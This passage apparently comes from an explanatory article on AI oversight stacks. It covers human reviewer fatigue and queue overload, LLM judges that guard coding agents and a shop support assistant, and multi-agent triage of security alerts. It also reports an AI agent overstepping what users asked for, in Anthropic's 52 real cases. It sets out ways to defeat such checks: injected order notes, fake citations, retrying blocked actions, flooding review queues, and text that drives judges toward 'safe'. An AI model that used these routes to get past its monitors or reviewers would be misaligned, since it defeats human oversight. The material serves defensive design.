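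Yang calls all five results reversals. That is too strong for the last one, in which GPT-5.5's apparent advantage as a judge from another vendor only shrinks by about half. But the first is enough to change which judge a developer would buy, because GPT-5.5 goes from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.

Neither count is right in general, because the answer depends on what happens after the escalation, and Yang's stack had no human reviewers. If reviewers stop a share *h* of the harmful actions they are sent, GPT-5.5's miss rate becomes

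(8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560

where 8 is the number of harmful actions it allowed or only warned about. Perfect reviewers give the 1.4% in the table, and having no reviewers, with escalated actions going ahead anyway, gives 9.8%. If reviewers stop 80%, the figure is 3.1%. Yang recommends reporting both counts when a stack contains a component that often escalates. A deployer who knows *h* can do better, but *h* depends on how many cases the reviewers receive.

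### When the queue is full

Suppose the judge in the online shop's support assistant escalates 200 tool calls a day. One reviewer who spends three minutes on each can review 160 in an eight-hour day, leaving 40. If the shop keeps those in the queue, 200 cases are waiting after five days, which is more than a day's work before any new ones arrive.

If undecided calls expire at the end of each day, the reviewer never sees 20% of escalations. In a fail-open system, those calls run. If the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful calls they read, the system stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the harmful calls it escalated. In a fail-closed system, the unread calls don't run, so a fifth of the customers with harmless escalated requests get no refund or address change.

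Now suppose someone sends enough unusual but harmless requests to add 200 escalations a day. The reviewer reaches 160 of the 400, so 60% expire unreviewed. The fail-open system stops only 36% of the harmful calls it escalates, although the reviewer is as careful as before. The fail-closed system refuses most of the harmless calls it escalates, which may be what the sender wanted.

Delays can become serious even when cases arrive more slowly than the reviewer can handle them. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. A reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour returns a decision in 6 minutes on average if 10 arrive, 30 minutes if 18 arrive, and an hour if 19 arrive. The shop therefore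 needs spare capacity, or its reviewer will come under pressure to read faster. To clear all 200 daily cases, the reviewer could spend an average of only 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each.

### Reviewers who tire

The example assumed that the reviewer is equally careful with every case. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated one who isn't. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be difficult, and had a language model score their risk. Every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ earlier reviews was

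r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by 2 percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, that happens after 65 reviews.

With that capacity, the safest policy was to escalate 64% of actions. Even then, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, because the scoring model allowed them or the tired reviewer approved them. When the model escalated everything, 57% got through. With the reviewer's capacity doubled to 50, the safest policy was to escalate 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the model escalated everything. When Turan left fatigue out and treated a missed dangerous action as far worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

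Turan also simulated a single malicious action that arrives after many routine ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions produced 44 reviews, and the malicious action got through about 40% of the time. When the system escalated only 26%, the malicious action still got through, but only once there were about 100 routine actions.

These results depend on Turan's assumption about how reviewers tire. Turan acknowledges that an optimum below full escalation follows directly from the formula, which gives reviewers no breaks and assumes they start out perfect. Turan didn't fit the formula to data from people, and suggests that a study doing so would be the first to measure fatigue in the review of agent actions. The advice to escalate less is therefore plausible, but nobody can yet say at what number of cases it applies.

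Reviewers may also disagree about what to stop. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Agreement among the three roles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but an evaluator can't assume that every escalated case has one correct answer.

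The reviewer may also have other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving its actions, checking its choices and anticipating the consequences. It argues that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and neglect how people behave during long periods of supervision. A Codex customer reviewing a paused action wants the task finished, so they have a reason to approve it quickly.

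### Guards who rely on other guards

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but people may check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities. He warned that extra guards could make a facility less secure.

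Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. An added guard might be working with the attackers, and one such insider can defeat all the other guards. Guards may also relax because they expect someone else to act, which he called social shirking. Finally, an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated these mechanisms in an organisation that hires more guards whenever security seems too low. Insiders made the policy backfire, while shirking made it less efficient and worsened the damage from insiders. Increased risk-taking didn't cause a failure by itself.

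The harm from shirking depends heavily on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds peaks at 84% (1 − 0.4²) with two guards, each 60% effective. It falls to 56% with five guards and to zero with six.

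Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage. If that percentage is 15%, the same calculation gives about 92% for five guards, followed by a slow decline. If it is 5%, five guards reach 99%. Adding guards can also increase their effort, since some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. Bunn concluded that no public data showed which of these curves was right. *Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar result from a formal model of people who monitor a system for errors. Adding monitors provides more chances to find an error but also gives each monitor more reason to leave the work to others, and either effect can be larger.

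Shirking affects a safeguard stack only through the people involved, because a classifier doesn't become less accurate when another classifier is running. A reviewer may approve a case quickly because a judge has already read it. A developer may accept a weaker classifier because a person will review its output, while that person trusts the classifier to have found anything serious. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) based an experiment on routine error checking on the idea that a person's effort depends on how reliable they believe the other checks to be.

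Bunn proposed collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers test real guards, though he noted that the guards always know when an exercise is taking place. A company can run a less conspicuous test by adding cases with known answers to the review queue and recording how many the reviewers stop on quiet and busy days. This would measure *h* and how far it falls as the number of cases rises.

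## Judges that read text an attacker wrote

One way to relieve tired reviewers is to have a judge decide some of the approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this in Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic made a similar change to its coding agent, Claude Code, and compared its judge with people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

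The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which provides some measurement of the fatigue that Turan had to assume. The testers were probably less careful than real customers because they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose.

The judge's block rate stayed flat over a session. But a judge receives its instructions and evidence as one stream of text, and an attacker may have written part of the evidence.

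### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the online shop's support assistant for a refund, and the model proposes a payment of £80. Software builds the judge's prompt by joining the shop's refund policy to the evidence, which includes the proposed call, the model's stated reason and perhaps an order note. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict. The software looks for the verdict in that output, then issues the refund, refuses it or sends it to the human reviewer. The software may also pass on the judge's explanation.

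Joining the texts creates the first risk. Labels and separators mark where the policy ends and the order note begins, but nothing enforces them, so the judge may follow an instruction in the note. If the evidence is too long, the software cuts some of it off or the call fails. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, had to leave one of their five guards out of some tests because most prompts with eight or more attached documents exceeded its length limit.

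The judge may also run out of tokens while reasoning, before it gives a verdict. This happened in about 20% of cases when She and colleagues set GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, to reason at length. A slow judge may instead exceed the software's time limit.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guard models, two of which, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes wrote harmful content, such as disinformation articles, instead of classifying the request. Software that looks only for the word "unsafe" and treats everything else as safe would let those requests through.

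Finally, the next component uses the judge's explanation as evidence. If the judge accepts a false claim from the order note, its explanation may repeat the claim. The human reviewer then reads the claim as the judge's own finding, with no sign that a customer wrote it.

### When there is no usable verdict

Suppliers differ on what happens by default when a judge times out or returns an unreadable answer. Optimizely's *Input guardrails FAQ* warns that its chat guardrails fail open, so a classifier error lets the message through. Mend's *error handling* describes a library that also lets requests continue by default, but has a strict setting that raises an error so the application can fail closed. Penserai's *llm guardrails* describes a system that blocks by default, on the grounds that an operator who turns on a check expects unchecked actions not to run. The system counts judge errors whether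 it is set to fail open or closed, so the operator can see how often the check fails.

Codex's reviewer blocks an action if the review times out, fails to start or returns malformed output, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, a developers' note on an early version. OpenAI writes in its documentation that Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

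The effect of the choice is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the share of harmful calls for which the judge returns no usable verdict, and *m* its miss rate on the others. Then

fail-open miss rate = u + (1 − u)m

fail-closed miss rate = (1 − u)m

If *u* is 2% and *m* is 5%, the shop misses 6.9% of harmful calls when it fails open and 4.9% when it fails closed. If an attacker finds text that keeps the judge from giving a verdict half the time, those rates become 52.5% and 2.5%. But the fail-closed shop also refuses every harmless call that gets no verdict, and someone could overload the judge to cause these refusals.

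The shop could let an order-status lookup proceed without a verdict but hold refunds and address changes, which are harder to undo. It could retry a timed-out call once before doing either. If it sent every failed call to a person, an outage would fill the review queue within minutes.

### A grader that declined to answer

A developer might estimate *u* from the judge's error rate on ordinary traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader shows why that estimate can be too low. The grader was a language model that scored the results of their experiment and did not guard a product, but like the judge, it read a request and a response and returned a label.

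The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses (3%). Of these, 197 came from the genetic search, the stronger attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent all 240 to a second grader from a different developer, which judged every one and labelled 167 as breaches (successful attacks), including 152 of the 197 from the genetic search. The 240 responses were about as long as the others, and none was a refusal by the target model. The first grader's own safety training probably made it decline to handle harmful text.

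Counting the grader's non-answers as "safe" would have lowered the genetic search's measured success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every component except the guard classifier, which had blocked almost everything before the grader saw it. With no component in place, the grader declined to judge 28 of the search's 300 attempts (9.3%), about three times its overall rate. If a judge in a live stack behaved the same way, failing open would let through a group of cases with a much higher share of successful attacks than usual. Failing closed would have been right for 167 of the 240 unjudged cases, or about 70%.

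#### The same question, asked twice

The grader was also inconsistent. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls to it, made at the setting intended to remove randomness. The detailed score differed in 17.6% of pairs, and the label changed between breach and non-breach in 4.7%.

An average disagreement rate of 4.7% can hide a small group of very unstable cases. For example, the grader would produce this rate if it chose between two verdicts at random, with equal odds, on only 9.4% of responses and were perfectly consistent on the rest.

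When a judge guards an agent, retrying a blocked action can work in those cases. Claude Code stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops after three in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. If each verdict is independent, an action that the judge blocks 95% of the time has about a 14% chance of getting through within three attempts. An action that it blocks half the time has an 87.5% chance, so the limit gives little protection there.

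Alotaibi and Ahmed judged each response five times, took the majority label, and reused it wherever the identical text appeared. Reusing the label would stop an agent from gaining by resubmitting the same action, but any small change to the action would trigger a new call to the judge. Taking a majority reduces random errors but, as in a voting stack, makes consistent ones more likely. If a text misleads the judge 90% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 99% of the time.

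One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses, mostly ones on which the grader had declined or changed its answer, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the second grader on 77% of the declined responses. Where the first grader's five votes had split, the researcher agreed with its majority 56% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researcher labelled 494 of the 618 as breaches, while the automated graders labelled 402, so the published success rates may be slightly low.

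### How far adversarial text moves a verdict

Most tests of injection against judges use quality judges, which rate a translation or choose the better of two answers. They show how easily injected text can change a verdict, but success rates may differ for a judge that protects a product.

Older and smaller models did badly as judges under attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduced a framework for attacking judges, which covers 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 models according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). An attack that combined several kinds of manipulation succeeded every time against three small open models. Judges of translations were much easier to mislead than judges of mathematics, where an attacker has less room to change the judge's impression without changing the answer. Rewording the judge's own prompt shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage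 points, even though all the prompts tested were clear and well structured.

Larger models resisted attacks better, though not reliably. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, succeeded between 25.3% and 45.7% of the time. Some of these attacks contained no instructions and only changed the material around the item being judged, so a filter that looks for commands wouldn't detect them.

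*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports more recent figures for language-model judges and the "decision models" intended to replace them. A planted note addressed to the evaluator reversed at most 4.7% of the verdicts of five decision models, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for language-model judges. It reversed 23.3% of a sixth decision model's verdicts and 49.0% of a seventh's. The type of model did not guarantee resistance, so a developer would have to test the specific model. Fake citations had a more uniform effect, changing about 30% of the verdicts of every language-model judge, including a version of Claude Opus that reasoned before answering. A judge can therefore ignore instructions planted in the evidence and still be misled by false support for a claim.

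#### Judges of harmful responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on a task closer to a guard's. It compared verdicts from four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on responses that five attacks had drawn from four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Earlier checks had found that judges agreed closely with people, but those checks hadn't covered the distorted text that attacks produce or the different styles of the models under attack.

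The result is less damning than it sounds, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the output in such tests. The paper's counts suggest that people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, about 22%, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.

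One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. Much of its apparent success came from harmless responses that the judge had flagged as harmful. The same selection would help an attacker against a guard, because someone who tries many variations will end up with those that the guard wrongly clears.

Judges also disagree about which responses count as successful attacks. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same stored responses to an attack involving computer code. All four found that the defence under test helped, but the attack success rates they gave differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed mainly about code that had the structure of an attack but lacked the part that does the damage. If different judges graded two stacks, a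 gap of that size between the stacks' results may come entirely from the judges.

### Irrelevant text

She and colleagues tested guards with text not written to mislead them. They took 6,795 harmful queries and attached passages from Wikipedia, as a system does when it retrieves documents to help a model answer. Then they compared each guard's verdict with and without the passages.

| Guard's task | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes from right to wrong |
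|---|---|---|
| Judging a harmful query | 10.9% | 72% |
| Judging a response to a harmful query | 8.4% | 64% (of 150 checked by hand) |
| Judging a harmless query | about 14% | 33% |

A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though usually fewer than relevant ones did. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of harmful queries, nearly always from right to wrong.

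On harmless queries, most changes corrected a false alarm. She et al. therefore suggest that ordinary informative text pushes guards towards "safe", whatever the query. A developer who attached documents to normal traffic could easily overlook this problem, because they would see fewer false refusals and might conclude that the guard had improved.

Longer reasoning barely helped. For GPT-oss-120B, it reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore any attached documents reduced changes for three of the five on queries and for all five on responses. But on queries, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong for four of the five guards.

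### Using the guarded model as its own judge

Text that manipulates an agent might also manipulate a judge built on the same model, and the judge might be lenient towards responses that resemble its own. Developers sometimes use this arrangement. The early Codex reviewer, for example, used the agent's model when its default OpenAI model wasn't available.

There is little evidence on whether a model is a weaker judge of its own responses. *ADVERSA* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 judge their own and one another's responses to attacks, and recorded which judgements were of a model's own work. The study had only 15 conversations and about 112 judgements per model, too few to establish a difference. It cites earlier work in which models favoured their own answers on ordinary tasks, but a safety-trained model might equally be stricter with itself when judging harm.

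Using a different model for the judge wouldn't be enough, since Yang found that judges from different vendors still missed many of the same actions. The judge's input may matter more, because even a judge that runs on the same model as the agent can't be misled by an order note it never receives.

### Giving the judge less to read

Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Code. The judge described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes all tool outputs, where most injections arrive, and everything the agent wrote about its actions, which might persuade the judge to allow a bad one. Anthropic found that restoring both kinds of text made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The judge missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users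 had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. Pramod and colleagues also found that judges missed far fewer harmful tasks when they read the whole conversation. These findings are compatible if the useful context is text from people the system has reason to trust. Such context is harder to provide for a public support assistant than for a coding agent, because the user may be the attacker.

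The shop could instead give its judge structured evidence. The shop's code would fill in the order total, the delivery status and the number of earlier refunds from its records. It would put the customer's explanation in a separate labelled field, or leave it out when the policy doesn't depend on it. Most of the benefit comes from the fields that the customer can't write in. Labelling alone is weak protection, as shown by the guards that were told to ignore documents.

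Independent testers commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested with the judge and the accompanying injection screen. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without those safeguards, so the test provides almost no evidence about what the judge added. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is more informative: attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran unguarded and 5.83% with Auto-review. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either company's judge.

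A judge can still misjudge trusted text after untrusted text is removed. Anthropic's judge missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

### Restricting what the judge returns

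A fixed verdict format solves the parsing problem. The first stage of Anthropic's judge returns a single token, yes or no, so the software can treat anything else as a missing verdict. The early Codex reviewer returned a risk score, and the software approved an action only if the score was below 80.

Restricting a judge's output doesn't make the judge harder to persuade, as the decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* show. It can also prevent the judge from reasoning. Anthropic's one-token stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of employees' ordinary actions. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first flags, reduced this to 0.4%. As in other cascades, it also increased misses, from 6.6% to 17% of the 52 real cases.

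Withholding the judge's explanation from the agent would keep any false claims in it from reaching the agent, but the agent would lose useful information. Anthropic returns the reason for a denial so that Claude can look for a safer way to do the task. The judge could instead pick from a short list of fixed reasons, such as "refund exceeds payment", which would keep much of that benefit without repeating any of the customer's words. The human reviewer needs more detail, so the shop should send the original records with the judge's summary and note who wrote each part.

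### A rule beside the judge

Code can enforce some limits without a judge. The shop's code can refuse any refund larger than the original payment, whatever the judge decides and whatever an order note says. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) supports this with experience from a production system. Six rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions brought its verdicts closer to expert labels only up to a point, and fixed checks in code succeeded where further rewriting had not. The resulting design still includes a language-model judge with the same weaknesses and relies on the surrounding checks to limit the damage.

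A judge can help with unfamiliar actions, where Yang's rule component did badly. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that, on such actions, hand-written rules were right 48% of the time and a strong general judge about 84% to 85% of the time. It doesn't claim that the judge was better on familiar actions. In the shop, a rule can cap the size of a refund, but the judge still has to decide whether the customer's story fits the order.

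A rule that approves an action in advance, unlike one that blocks it, lets the action run without the judge's review. Claude Code's users had often written approval rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends those rules while it is on, because the commands they cover are the ones most capable of causing damage.

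## Multi-agent triage

Some companies use a chain of agents to decide which warnings need a person's attention. The clearest example is security, where an operations centre may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day from software that watches the company's computers and network. Most are harmless. Triage is the first look at each alert, after which someone closes it or escalates it for a fuller investigation. A closed alert may never be reviewed again.

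A single language model can do triage, but it has to decide what to look for, find it in noisy logs and judge the result. Several developers have split this work among agents, so that one chooses what to investigate, others collect evidence and another judges it. A claim can change or lose its source each time one agent passes it to another. The agents also start from text that the attacker may have written.

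### How CORTEX divides the work

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay et al., 2025) describes a triage system with four roles. An orchestrator runs the process and checks the hand-offs. A behaviour analysis agent reads the alert and chooses one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual cloud logins or command-line activity. Evidence agents query the company's systems through typed tools, which accept and return data in fixed formats. For example, one tool retrieves a user's record and another searches raw logs. Finally, a reasoning agent compares the findings and writes a report with a verdict.

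Each workflow has its own test for escalation. The impossible travel workflow escalates if an account is active in two places more than 500 miles apart within a time too short for the journey. If any workflow escalates, the whole system does, as in a veto stack. But the behaviour analysis agent decides which workflows run, so the front of the system is a cascade. If that agent chooses the wrong workflow, the evidence agents can do their jobs correctly and still miss the attack.

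Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations that analysts had carried out at real companies. They compared it with a single model that had no tools and one that had the same tools. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of escalated alerts that deserved it, with recall (R), the share of deserving alerts that the system escalated:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| System | F1 on alerts that needed action | Reported false positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
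|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 s |
| Single model with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 44.6 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152.4 s |

Specialisation is a plausible reason for this substantial improvement. The single model was allowed as many tool calls as CORTEX but made only 1.3 per alert, while CORTEX made 3.1. Separate roles also let a developer improve one agent at a time. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) trained only the agent that chooses questions in a four-agent system for denial-of-service alerts. That agent was small enough for a company to run on its own machines, and its false positive rate was 4.9%, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini.

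CORTEX's results don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work, because CORTEX also used 5.7 times as many tokens as the single model with tools, and its evidence agents followed tests calibrated for each workflow. The false positive rate is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues write that they calculated it on predictions that an alert needed no action, but a false positive is normally a wrong prediction that an alert needs action. The main results therefore don't show how many real attacks CORTEX closed as needing no action.

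### One alert from arrival to verdict

Suppose an employee of the online shop opens an email attachment, and a program on their laptop then downloads a file. The shop's detection software raises an alert, which goes to a system organised like CORTEX.

The shop's software wrote some of the alert, including the time, the laptop's name and the detection rule. The email's sender could have chosen the subject line, the attachment's file name, the command that ran and the user-agent string (a label a program sends to a website to identify itself).

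| Stage | What it adds | How an outsider can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | The alert | By choosing the subject, file name, command and user-agent string |
| Behaviour analysis agent | A choice of workflows | By making the event resemble a different kind |
| Evidence agents | Search results and a written finding | By writing text that the searches return |
| Reasoning agent | A verdict and a report | Through any claim that a finding repeats |

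An evidence agent now reports that the attachment is an invoice viewer used by the finance team. This is evidence if the agent found the program in the shop's software inventory, but an inference if it guessed from the employee's job. If it relied on the file name, it is only repeating what the attacker wrote. A reasoning agent that receives only the sentence can't tell which of these happened, and may close the alert as suspicious but expected behaviour. CORTEX's reports link findings to evidence, so an analyst could trace the mistake, but the report on a closed alert may go unread.

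Closing a real alert lets the attack continue. Escalating a false one wastes an analyst's time, and could stop an employee from working if the agents can also lock accounts. An attacker can also delay analysts from reaching real cases, without deceiving any agent, by doing enough genuinely suspicious things to fill the queue.

It is hard to prevent both wrongly closed alerts and false escalations. CORTEX escalates an alert whenever any workflow does, so an attacker who misleads one evidence agent can't close an alert that another escalates. But misleading one agent is enough to cause a false escalation, which adds to the analysts' queue.

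### Why agents close real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied accidental triage failures in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The attackers in their data targeted a network and did not try to mislead the triage system. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a searchable log system and tested agents on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Each agent started with one alert and had to decide what to search for.

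The study tested five ways of organising the investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest method ran up to three searches and then decided. It had the best F1 score, 0.744, but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A majority vote of three investigations closed 54.2%. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own work, closed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens as the simplest method.

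Wrong closures often followed searches that found nothing. ReAct, a method in which each search result guides the next search, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. This doesn't prove that empty results caused the closures, since attacks that leave few records may also be harder to recognise. An empty result might only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a name, yet the agents didn't search more carefully before closing an alert. Four of the five methods retrieved fewer records before closing than before escalating.

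#### Reviewing a decision in the same context

Tsegai and colleagues also measured how a model's decisions changed when it reviewed them with all its earlier reasoning still in view. A review method called Self-Refine corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the F1 score fell from 0.665 to 0.550. Another method, Chain-of-Verification, corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the score fell from 0.669 to 0.371.

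The two reviews caused opposite errors. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which increased false escalations from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification closed more alerts, which reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had found no new record and was only reinterpreting those it already had.

This experiment tested one model reviewing its own work. It gives developers a reason to worry about several agents sharing one context, but it didn't test that setup.

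### What a separate reviewer changed

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA. An agent called the Strategist chooses the searches, then proposes a verdict and cites the records that support it. Ordinary code runs the searches and writes the results to a ledger whose entries nobody can overwrite. An Adversary reads the proposal and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence. A Judge then decides, or asks for another round of searches. To close an alert, the Judge needs either evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it.

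On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed only 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and had an F1 score of 0.958. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. It used about as many tokens as Chain-of-Verification.

The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all correctly. Each was a proposal to escalate a harmless alert. The Judge never stopped the Strategist from closing an alert for a real attack, so AIDA's large reduction in missed attacks must have come from the earlier stages.

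A smaller test in which the researchers removed agents supports this. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for 300 alerts, 54 of which came from attacks.

| Agents present | Attacks closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
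| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. Much of this may be because it was instructed to consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm, to try other searches when one finds nothing, and to treat signs of an attack tool in the alert as sufficient reason to escalate. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

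A separate context was not enough to make a reviewer reliable. When the Adversary made the final decision, the system escalated nine harmless alerts, more than the Strategist did alone. Giving that decision to a separate Judge produced the only statistically clear improvement. Tsegai and colleagues don't report a test that isolates the effect of shared context, which would require giving the same reviewer the same cases with and without the investigator's reasoning.

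Two detection rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so much of the difference between AIDA and the other methods may come from how they treated one kind of alert. Code that escalated everything from those two rules would have had an F1 score of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. However, nobody could have known to write that code without seeing the answers, and the same rules might produce many harmless alerts on another network. AIDA also did well on 337 alerts from a second scenario, missing one of 20 attacks, but the researchers give no results for the other methods there.

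AIDA's F1 score also depended on the choice of model. It was 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but 0.098 with the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

### Agents that follow one another

When agents read one another's conclusions, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this effect in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after being told that other models had chosen a different answer. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to its peers' wrong one.

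| Questions | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Factual recall without options (SimpleQA) | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. But even among correct answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% on the general questions and 34.4% on the science questions.

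Good advice from peers may not make up for bad advice. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small models the answers of six simulated peers. Compared with a group that disagreed, six wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%. Six correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of the gap is probably because the questions a model gets wrong are harder. The effect also varied widely by model, as the wrong peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers but only 18.4% of Gemma-2-9B's.

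More capable models may conform less. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that six models that reliably solved its tasks conformed 10.4% of the time, less than the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch found in people in 1951. But each model conformed most on the hardest tasks, and Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed most when they couldn't check the answer themselves. None of these studies tested triage, but this may be a problem there, because an agent can't work out by reasoning whether the shop's finance team uses a particular program.

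Telling agents to resist pressure can also make them reject useful corrections. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised the share of correct answers that models kept on the general questions by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of useful corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning improved both rates, but only on subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer.

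A developer can instead control what each agent sees and when. If every evidence agent records its initial finding before seeing the others', the group can't influence that finding. AIDA does this only partly, since its Adversary sees the Strategist's verdict and stated confidence before it starts.

Tsegai and colleagues' results show why separate investigations can be worthwhile, even with the same model. The best of the five original methods caught 134 of the 225 attacks, but together the five caught 199. Escalating every alert that any of them escalated would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts, compared with AIDA's 12, so separate investigations still require a good way to settle disagreements.

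### Claims that change between agents

Even when agents don't disagree, a claim can change as they pass it along. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset, which had too little evidence to confirm or reject them. When the same small model filled all five positions, 62.67% of the claims kept their original meaning to the end, compared with only 31.33% when five different models were used. Others gained details, lost part of their meaning or came to contradict the original.

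Cao and Dou then attached a provenance record to each claim, listing its source, its evidence, whether anything supported it, and which agents had handled it. The share of claims that kept their meaning rose to 96.95% with one model and 95.73% with five. The records may not explain all of this large improvement, because the agents also returned the claim in its own structured field, which may have encouraged them to copy it. The experiment didn't separate the two effects.

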